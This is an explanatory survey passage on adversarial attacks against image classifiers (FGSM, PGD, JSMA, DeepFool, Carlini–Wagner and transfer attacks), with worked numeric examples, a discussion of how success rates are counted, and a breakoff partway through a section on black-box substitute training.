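# Adversarial attacks on deep networks: untargeted, targeted, transferable, neuron-coverage and semantic attacks compared

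## What defines an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer while the right answer stays the same. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after the change, but the network now labels it "dog". Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, date the discovery of adversarial examples for deep networks to 2013. Image classifiers have been the most common target since then.

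Some people run adversarial attacks because a real adversary might, for instance to get a malicious program past a malware filter. Others want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, which random testing is poor at revealing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) explains that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack searches for failures deliberately. The same guide describes an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the attacks compared here, these correspond to a success criterion (the test that an altered input must pass), a perturbation budget (the set of changes the attacker may make) and a level of access to the model.

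### Scores, loss and the input gradient

A classifier is a function that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a row of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a neural network, these numbers pass through layers of units called neurons. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes how each neuron works. It multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's label is the class with the highest score.

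A toy version fits on a page. Take a grey image of four pixels, x = (0.60, 0.20, 0.60, 0.35), which shows a cat, and a classifier with two classes and no hidden layers:

- cat score = 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₃ + 0·x₄ = 2.8
- dog score = 3·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0·x₃ + 2·x₄ = 2.7

The classifier narrowly answers "cat". Training measures how good an answer is with a loss, a number that falls as the model puts more probability on the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and takes minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. Here the probability of cat is 52.5%, so the loss is 0.644.

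An attack adjusts the image to raise the loss while holding the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. The attack is guided by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one number per pixel giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For the toy image, the gradient is (0.95, −0.48, −1.43, 0.95), so brightening the first and last pixels or darkening the middle two raises the loss, and the third pixel has the most effect.

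Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write small changes as fractions of 255. Suppose the attacker brightens the first pixel by 8/255, leaves the second alone, darkens the third by 8/255 and brightens the fourth by 4/255. The cat score drops to 2.74, the dog score rises to 2.83, and the label changes from cat to dog. The loss rises by 0.094, compared with the 0.089 estimated from the gradient alone. In a deep network, this estimate can become inaccurate much faster as the image moves further from the original, so many attacks take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

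### The perturbation budget

Researchers commonly use three Lp norms to measure the size of a change. Suppose four pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255, change by 8, 0, 8 and 4. The L0 norm counts the values that changed, which is 3. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of squares, which is √(8² + 0² + 8² + 4²)/255 = 12/255, or about 0.047. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, which is 8/255, or about 0.031.

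A norm-bounded attack has a budget ε, the maximum distance allowed from the original. The toy change is within an L-infinity budget of 8/255 but exceeds one of 4/255. It also exceeds an L0 budget of one pixel, the restriction used in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017).

Budgets in different norms, or for images of different sizes, do not convert simply into each other. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 0.06 for the four-pixel image, about 1.7 for a 32-by-32 colour image and about 12 for a 224-by-224 one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the mean squared change per value to compare attacks on the same pictures at several resolutions.

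There are two ways of using a distance, and Carlini and colleagues write down both. A fixed-budget attack looks for the worst error within a set distance:

max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y the correct label, L the loss and D the distance. A minimum-distance attack instead looks for the smallest D(x, x′) at which the model misclassifies x′. Results for an attack with a fixed ε are naturally reported as a success rate at that ε, and results for a minimum-distance attack as an average or median distance.

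The limit on how much an attack may change an image has to be measured from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) examines code that Zhang and colleagues wrote to break a defence Fort had co-authored. The code ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit in each round from the output of the previous one. By the fourth round the total change was about 30.5/255, and it could reach 160/255, where noise obscures the image. Zhang and a senior co-author acknowledged the mistake. With the limit applied correctly, Fort measured accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the attack paper had reported nearly zero. Fort's figure is preliminary and comes from a stronger version of the defence than the one Zhang's team attacked, so the error explains only an unknown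 part of the difference.

### Success and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong label t chosen beforehand, f(x′) = t. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses these two conditions. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes, but the targeted goal is far narrower when there are a thousand. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. For example, a malware writer wants a filter to classify a malicious program as harmless, but doesn't need it to classify a harmless program as malicious.

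The literature has used three reference points for deciding whether a model's answer is "wrong". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, following earlier theoretical work, distinguish cases where the model's label for the altered input differs from its label for the original, from the correct label of the original, or from the correct label of the altered input. Suppose the model mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog, and a small change makes it answer "cat". Under the first definition this is a successful attack, although it corrected an error. Under the other two, the unaltered photograph already qualifies because the model misclassifies it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) explicitly accepts that a change of zero is an adversarial perturbation where the model is wrong to begin with. All three definitions agree when the model classifies the original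 correctly and the change doesn't affect the correct label, and most experiments assume both conditions.

How an attacker can search for an adversarial example depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights, but other access varies, as *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) shows in a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. Some attackers can query the model repeatedly before choosing an input and estimate a gradient from the replies, which may contain the score of every class, the scores of the top few, or only the winning label. Others cannot query the model, so they have to build the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a different network whose weights they have, and hope that it also fools the victim model.

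Carlini and colleagues recommend evaluating defences with white-box tests, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that meet the success criterion. Papers disagree about which inputs belong in the denominator. Take two models, each tested on 1,000 images with an untargeted attack, and assume that images the model first got wrong stay wrong:

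| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 950 | 700 |
| Of those, wrong after the attack | 380 | 280 |
| Success rate over images first correct | 40% | 40% |
| Success rate over all images | 43% | 58% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 57% | 42% |

The attack works equally well on both models by the first count, but looks much stronger against model B by the second. The whole difference comes from mistakes that model B makes without the attack. By the second count, an attack that changed nothing would score 5% on model A and 30% on model B.

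*SoundBreak* (2026), which studies audio attacks on models that also take video and text, and *SAIPAS* (2025), which studies attacks on radar images, calculate the attack success rate using only inputs that the model got right before the attack. The reason given in *SoundBreak* is to keep ordinary errors from inflating the rate. *XSub* (2024) and *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) divide by all test inputs. Neither method is a mistake, but the resulting rates are not directly comparable.

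Conversion is possible if a paper also gives the clean accuracy, meaning accuracy before any attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the identity

accuracy after attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate),

with the success rate taken over images first correct. It follows that the two rates differ by (1 − clean accuracy) × (1 − success rate). The gap vanishes as an attack approaches 100%, so for strong white-box attacks the choice hardly matters. It matters for weak attacks and for inaccurate models.

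A success rate also means little without the attack's budget, the limit on how much it may change the input. An attacker with no limit can replace the whole image. For unbounded attacks, Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the distance between the original and altered inputs instead of a success rate.

### Whether the correct label survives

Experimenters who set a perturbation budget assume that no change within it alters the correct label. If that assumption is false, an altered image that the model labels "dog" might now show a dog, and the model would be right. Experimenters rarely check this. They keep the original label and count any other prediction as an error.

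The norm of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether it changes what an image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, with changes of equal L2 size. In one, a pineapple replaces the bird, while in the other, random noise leaves the bird plainly recognisable as a goldfinch. The paper also proves that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because labelling each new image like its nearest labelled neighbour would then classify everything perfectly.

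Their main experiment used MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits. For a given digit, the program found the most similar training image of another digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within the budget. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. The team made 100 such images per norm and asked people to label them, counting a label as changed only if more than 70% agreed on the new digit. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the label changed on 21% of the images. At 0.4, it changed on 37% of the program's images and 88% of those the researchers altered by hand. One model was mathematically proven to keep the test label on 87% of test images under any change within 0.4. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images, because it kept giving the original digit, such as "3" for an image that had become a 5.

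These figures show that common MNIST budgets allow changes that alter an image's correct label. They do not show how often an ordinary attack makes such a change, because Tramèr and colleagues deliberately searched for them. MNIST budgets are also large, since 0.3 is more than nine times 8/255.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked whether attacked images still fit their original labels. They ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their most robust model got 2,629 wrong. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those altered images, and by the team's rule 727 no longer fitted their original label. Excluding these 727 raises the model's accuracy from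 73.7% to 79.5%.

The panel had only three people, all insiders, and the result also depends on the model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool specially hardened networks also fooled people more easily. An ordinary network can be fooled by much fainter changes, so for such a network the assumption at 8/255 is probably safer than the figure of 727 suggests. The problem grows as models improve. Fort reports something similar from a lecture where the audience saw only two images. Given a short list of classes, they agreed with the model that one of them, an altered image of a house, was a road.

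Some attacks don't use a norm to limit the change, so they need another way to ensure that the true label stays the same. A malicious program, for example, must still work after it is altered. For images, people can judge whether the label still applies. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) had five annotators vote on whether each altered image still showed the same item as the original. Such images are one kind of unrestricted adversarial example, in which the change is limited by something other than pixel distance.

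### The five families

The five families are named for different parts of an attack. Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which need a particular one, are named for their success criterion. Transferable attacks are named for the model that decides success, since the attacker makes the input on a surrogate model and scores it on a victim model. Neuron-coverage attacks are named for the search objective, which is to find inputs that cause errors and also activate neurons that the other test inputs left inactive. Semantic attacks are named for the kind of change the budget allows, namely to a meaningful property, such as colour, pose or hair, that can vary without changing the correct label.

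An attack can belong to several categories at once. If someone recolours a photograph of a car until a surrogate network classifies it as a boat, and a second network then also classifies it as a boat, the attack is semantic, targeted and transferable.

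## 2013 to 2017: untargeted and targeted attacks within a norm bound

Six norm-bounded attacks from 2013 to 2017 became standard points of comparison. All assume white-box access, but they differ in the norm, in how they use the distance, and in the label they aim for.

| Attack | Year | Norm | Use of the distance | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS attack | 2013 | L2 | minimum-distance | one chosen wrong label |
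| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 2014 | L-infinity | fixed-budget | any wrong label |
| Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) | 2015 | L0 | minimum-distance, up to a cap | one chosen wrong label |
| DeepFool | 2015 | L2 | minimum-distance | any label except the model's first answer |
| Carlini–Wagner attacks | 2016 | L0, L2 and L-infinity | minimum-distance | one chosen wrong label |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 2017 | L-infinity | fixed-budget | any wrong label |

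### A four-pixel example

Take a grey image of four pixels, all at 0.5, and a linear classifier with three classes. The image belongs to class A, and the classifier gets it right by these margins:

- A's lead over B = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ − 0.4 = 0.6
- A's lead over C = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1.2 = 0.8

If the attacker can move each pixel by up to ε, a lead shrinks most when every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction reduces it. The lead then falls by ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 6 for B and 4 for C. The lead over B therefore reaches zero at ε = 0.6/6 = 0.1, and the lead over C at ε = 0.8/4 = 0.2. A slightly larger ε changes the label.

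With a budget of 0.15, an untargeted attack succeeds. Lowering the first and third pixels to 0.35 and raising the other two to 0.65 changes A's lead over B from 0.6 to −0.3, so the label becomes B. An attack targeted at C fails, because even the most effective change, lowering all four pixels to 0.35, leaves A ahead of C by 0.2. No image within the budget has the label C, so a better search wouldn't help.

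B is also the nearer label in the other two norms. Its L2 distance is 0.6/√10, or about 0.19, compared with 0.4 for C. Setting one pixel to zero is enough to reach B, but reaching C requires changing two.

The untargeted distance is always the smallest of the targeted ones, since reaching any wrong label will do.

### L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". Their abstract describes the search as maximising the network's prediction error, which sounds untargeted, but the problem they wrote down already has a target label l:

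minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here r is the change and m the number of pixel values. The second condition keeps every value a legal brightness. The first is awkward for an optimiser, because a label stays constant and then jumps, which leaves no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss:

minimise c·|r| + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The first term pulls the image back towards the original, and the second pulls it towards label l. They solved this with a version of L-BFGS that keeps each variable within upper and lower limits. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. They repeated the search with different values of c, since a high c keeps the change small but may leave the label unchanged. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*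 gives the same objective with the distance squared.

In the best-known result, Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs of various things so that AlexNet labelled them "ostrich". AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If they measured distortion as they did on MNIST, by the root mean square change per pixel, that is less than 2/255.

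Their MNIST tests show that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. In a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training set to zero. Random noise of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the images. Some of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks.

L-BFGS was slow, taking several seconds per image even on small networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the whole optimisation with one gradient computation:

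x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the most damaging change the L-infinity bound allows. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with ε = 0.25 on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

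Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because common designs behave too linearly. Others had suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. If a linear score has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, a sign step changes the score by εmn. With 150,000 inputs, weights of average magnitude 0.01 and ε = 0.007, each pixel changes by less than 2/255, but the score changes by 10.5. If each pixel instead moved up or down by ε at random, the score would typically change by about 0.03.

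Their evidence was that such a crude linear step fools networks. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it caused errors on 89.4% of test images for a maxout network, a design whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong. The team had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images first, so an ε of 0.1 is not a tenth of the original brightness range.

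The linearity argument works well for small changes, but later ImageNet results suggest it is weaker for large ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported that FGSM caused errors on 63% to 69% of images for every ε they tried between 2/255 and 32/255. If the network were close to linear over that range, the largest ε, sixteen times the smallest, should have caused many more errors.

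Trying several values of ε can turn FGSM into a rough minimum-distance attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another review, cautions that the result may not be the smallest change, because the search covers only one direction.

### Untargeted and targeted losses

FGSM raises the loss on the correct label and leaves open which label replaces it. To aim at a particular label t, the attacker computes the loss on t and lowers it, so both the label and the sign in the formula change:

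- untargeted: maximise L(x′, y), with the step x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))
- targeted: minimise L(x′, t), with the step x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The untargeted and targeted steps are identical with two classes but can conflict with three, as the four-pixel image shows. Under cross-entropy, the untargeted gradient weights each rival class's contribution by its probability, here 27% for B and 22% for C. Darkening the first and third pixels favors both rivals, so the gradient there is −0.77. On the second and fourth pixels, brightening favors B and darkening favors C. B's contribution is slightly larger, so the gradient is only 0.05, but the sign step ignores size and brightens both pixels by the full ε, which leads to B. The loss on C has a positive gradient on all four pixels, so a step targeted at C darkens them all.

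On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed by causing an uninteresting error, because many of the 1,000 classes are similar. Kurakin and colleagues gave this as a reason for using targeted attacks in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which is usually very different from the true label, to cause errors such as mistaking a dog for an airplane.

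An attack's loss and its success criterion are separate choices. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues reported that repeated steps towards the least likely label caused misclassification in more than 99% of cases. The loss was targeted at that label, but they counted any wrong label as a success.

### Few pixels, or the nearest boundary

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, limited how many pixels change and let each one change completely. Their attack, JSMA, uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class score F_j rises as each pixel gets brighter. For a target t, it gives pixel i the value

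S[i] = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

provided that brightening the pixel raises the target's score and lowers the total of the others. Otherwise the value is zero. The team found that very few single pixels meet both conditions, so they rated pairs. In their illustration, brightening one pixel raises the target's score at a rate of 5 but also raises the others at 0.1, so it fails. A second pixel lowers the others at a rate of 6 but also lowers the target at 0.5, so it fails too. Together they give +4.5 and −5.9, and the pair qualifies.

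JSMA sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. It stops when the network gives the target label or after changing 112 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. Because this greedy search never takes back a pixel, it finds a small set of pixels but not necessarily the smallest.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on 30,000 digits, targeting each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack reached the target label in 97.10% of attempts, changing an average of 32 pixels, or 4.02% of the image, when it succeeded. A version that darkened pixels reached the target in only 64.7% of attempts.

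Changes this strong are easy to see, so the team checked whether the digits were still legible, which few experimenters did at the time. People recruited online correctly labelled 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those altered within the 112-pixel limit, and 71% of those altered beyond it. People could therefore still read most of the digits altered within the limit, though a small part of the 97.10% of attacks counted as successful may have produced images that no longer clearly showed the original digit. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) added an untargeted version of the attack.

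Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, returned to the L2 norm and dropped the target. Their attack starts from the geometry of a linear classifier, where two classes meet at a flat boundary on which their scores tie. If the model's first answer is class a, the distance to the boundary with class k is

|f_k(x) − f_a(x)| / ‖w_k − w_a‖₂

where f_k is the score of class k and w_k its weights. DeepFool computes this for every other class and moves the image to the nearest boundary. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so it then recomputes the gradients at the new point and moves again, until the label changes. A final 2% extra carries the image across the boundary. For the L-infinity norm, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute weight differences, which gives the 0.6/6 and 0.8/4 of the four-pixel example.

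Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 size of each change by the L2 size of the image and averaged the results. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average was 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for FGSM, about 25 times as much. This comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it uses L2, while FGSM was designed for L-infinity. They also gave FGSM one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, so easy images were changed much more than necessary. The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer, and the difference in size is much smaller. On a small MNIST network, DeepFool averaged 0.20 and L-BFGS 0.25. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than four seconds.

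DeepFool counts any change from the model's original prediction as a success. CaffeNet, one of the networks tested on ImageNet, misclassified 42.6% of the photographs before any attack, so its average distance may include some distances to the correct label.

### The Carlini–Wagner attacks

By 2016, defensive distillation appeared to have stopped the existing attacks. Its designers reported that it cut the attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. The defence trains a second network on the class probabilities that a first network outputs. It divides the second network's scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities, but only during training.

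Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed that adversarial examples still existed and that much of this success came from numerical rounding. With a constant of 100, the network learns scores about 100 times larger to compensate. Once the division is removed, the winning class gets a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the others to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also rounds to zero, so attacks such as L-BFGS have no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner explained JSMA's failure differently, and could not explain why FGSM still failed after they had rescaled the scores.

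Their own L2 attack works on the scores directly:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Z_i is the score of class i before its conversion to a probability, and g measures how far the target t's score is below the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 0, g reaches zero once the target's score equals that highest score, and the optimiser can then improve only by shrinking the change. With cross-entropy, it could also improve by increasing confidence in the target. A positive κ requires the target's score to exceed the others by a margin, which Carlini and Wagner used to make examples that also fool other networks.

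They compared seven loss functions before choosing this one. With random targets on MNIST, cross-entropy always reached the target but with about 25% more distortion. A loss with the same form as g, but computed from probabilities instead of scores, reached the target only 44% of the time. Its gradient is very small near the original image, so the distance term keeps the image from changing.

Two further details make the search reliable. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the distance by the constant c, but this attack multiplies the loss by c instead, so it uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. The attack also writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w, which can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always stays between 0 and 1.

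The other two norms need indirect methods. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the L2 attack can no longer reach the target by changing the remaining pixels. For L-infinity, penalising only the largest change made the optimiser alternate between two pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time all changes fell below it.

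All three attacks reached the target on every image tested from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change to the image was, so the size of the change is the more useful measure. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with random targets, the L2 attack's changes had an average L2 distance of 0.33. Distillation raised that average to 0.60, which is some protection, but far less than cutting the attack's success rate to 0.5% would be.

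### Easy, random and hard targets

A targeted success rate depends on who picks the target. Carlini and Wagner reported three cases. In the best case, they attacked towards every wrong label and kept the easiest. In the average case, they drew one wrong label at random, and in the worst case, they kept the hardest. Their figures for FGSM, in its targeted form, and for their own attacks differ greatly across the three:

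| Target | FGSM success, CIFAR-10 | FGSM success, ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner L2 distance, ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner pixels changed, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 99% | 100% | 0.32 | 48 |
| Random | 51% | 2% | 0.96 | 410 |
| Hardest | 1% | 0% | 2.22 | 5,200 |

The top row alone makes FGSM look like an excellent attack on ImageNet, while the bottom row alone makes it look useless.

A targeted attack can fail because the budget is too small or because the method doesn't find a suitable image that exists. In the four-pixel example, no method could have reached C within the budget of 0.15. FGSM's failures in the table are of the second kind. Carlini and Wagner let ε grow as far as necessary and recorded a failure only if no value gave the target label. Their own attacks reached the same classes every time, so suitable images did exist, but a single straight step of any length almost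 never lands in the hardest class.

Their claim that they could give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel also depends on the choice of target. Flipping that bit changes a pixel by at most 1/255, or about 0.004. Their average L-infinity distance was 0.004 for the easiest target, which fits the claim, but 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the hardest, or two to three brightness levels. These changes are still invisible, but they are larger than flipping the lowest bit allows.

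The real extremes on ImageNet are probably further apart than the table shows. Carlini and Wagner say they sampled 100 of the 999 possible target labels per image to save time, and the easiest label in such a sample is rarely the easiest overall.

The easiest-target case amounts to an untargeted attack by exhaustive search. Carlini and Wagner describe ordinary untargeted attacks as a faster but often less accurate way to do this. Images that the model already misclassifies need no change to reach their easiest target. Their CIFAR-10 network was about 80% accurate, so its easiest-target distances may look smaller than they would over correctly classified images alone. On ImageNet, they attacked only images that the network initially classified correctly.

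Papernot and colleagues had already found with JSMA that 1 and 7 were difficult labels to produce, and that 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This may be partly because the method could only add ink, and a 1 has very little. They tried all nine wrong labels equally often, so their 97.10% success rate corresponds to the average case.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM's single step is cheap but easily goes astray on a curved loss. Kurakin and colleagues had already improved it by taking many small steps, which they called the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised this as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimising under a constraint:

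xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y)) )

Here xᵏ is the image after k steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. For the L-infinity norm, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The code that Fort examined broke this rule. Mądry and colleagues also started each run from a random point within the budget, so that an attacker could try several times and keep the result that was worst for the network. On CIFAR-10, they trained against attacks of 7 steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

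Carlini and Wagner had used the name "projected gradient descent" for a slightly different procedure that clips pixels to the valid brightness range but doesn't limit the distance from the original image.

Mądry and colleagues wanted a strong attack mainly in order to train against it. They posed training as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the weights: the average over images of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ within the budget ]

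The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget untargeted attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly trained on FGSM examples, which cut their MNIST network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network may learn to resist only the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large-budget FGSM examples, the networks showed no resistance to PGD.

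Their network trained against PGD did better. On CIFAR-10, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacks. Assuming PGD didn't correct any misclassified images, it succeeded on about 48% of the images the network first got right. On MNIST, with a larger budget of 0.3, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran.

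On MNIST, the network's accuracy also fell as the attacker put in more effort, from 95.6% after FGSM to 93.2% after 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% after 100 steps, and 89.3% with 20 random starts of 100 steps each. Each figure is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy against a perfect attacker. A targeted variant with 40 steps reduced accuracy to 92.7%, compared with 93.2% for the untargeted one. The gap is small and could be chance, but an untargeted loss does not always find the errors that a targeted one finds.

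Mądry and colleagues went further and conjectured that PGD is in practice as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. On CIFAR-10, a version that used the Carlini–Wagner loss left 46.8% accuracy, close to PGD's 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. The restarts all used the same method on the same loss, so the results couldn't rule out that a different loss would give a stronger attack. The gains from extra starts on MNIST also show that images with similar losses can receive different labels when they lie close to a decision boundary.

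These accuracies are now history, and researchers usually test norm-bounded robustness with a fixed group of attacks such as AutoAttack.

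## 2013 to 2019: attacks that transfer between models

The attacks from 2013 to 2017 described above all use the gradient of the model under attack. A transfer attack uses the gradient of a surrogate model instead, and succeeds only if the resulting input also fools the model under attack. The budget and the goal stay the same.

The four-pixel image shows how transfer can succeed or fail. The untargeted attack changed its pixels by (−0.15, 0.15, −0.15, 0.15), which cut A's lead over B from 0.6 to −0.3. Suppose the classifier it attacked is the surrogate, and two victims also start with A ahead of B by 0.6 but weight the pixels differently. All three models compute A's lead over C as before, and it stays at 0.8 because the four changes sum to zero.

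| Model | Pixel weights in A's lead over B | Lead after the change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (2, −1, 2, −1) | −0.3 | B |
| Victim 1 | (2, −1, 1, −1) | −0.15 | B |
| Victim 2 | (2, 1, 2, 0) | 0.15 | A |

The attack transfers to victim 1 because victim 1's weights all have the same signs as the surrogate's. On victim 2, brightening the second pixel increases A's lead, and brightening the fourth has no effect. Victim 2 is still vulnerable, because an attacker with its weights could darken the first three pixels by 0.15 and bring A's lead down to −0.15. A failed transfer attack therefore doesn't show that no adversarial example exists within the budget.

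### The first tests across models

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer in the same paper that introduced adversarial examples. They made minimum-distance examples for six small MNIST models and fed each set to the other five. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units fooled a network with layers of 200 units on 6.6% of images, while examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one on 20.3%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

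Some of the higher error rates in that experiment are misleading. One linear classifier, trained with an extreme penalty on large weights, misclassified 21.1% of the examples from the 100-unit network, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

Those models were all trained on the same data. To test whether attacks also transfer between models trained on different data, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and a third network with the same design as the first on the other half. They then altered test images until the first network misclassified all of them, and measured the other two networks' errors on those images.

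| Change to the test images | Errors, different size and same half | Errors, same size and other half |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, average size 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the original size, the examples barely transferred to the network with different training data. Enlarging the change without altering its direction raised that network's error rate from 5.9% to 43%. A minimum-distance attack stops as soon as the surrogate's label changes, and another model's boundary may lie slightly farther away. In the four-pixel example, moving every pixel by 0.11 fools the surrogate, but fooling victim 1 takes more than 0.12.

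*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses attacks that make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer within a fixed perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner's margin κ serves the same purpose.

### Training a substitute by querying the victim

An attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data relies partly on luck, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out. If they can query the victim, they can instead train the surrogate to imitate it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do this when the victim returns only its winning label. They called the imitation a substitute, and trained it as follows:

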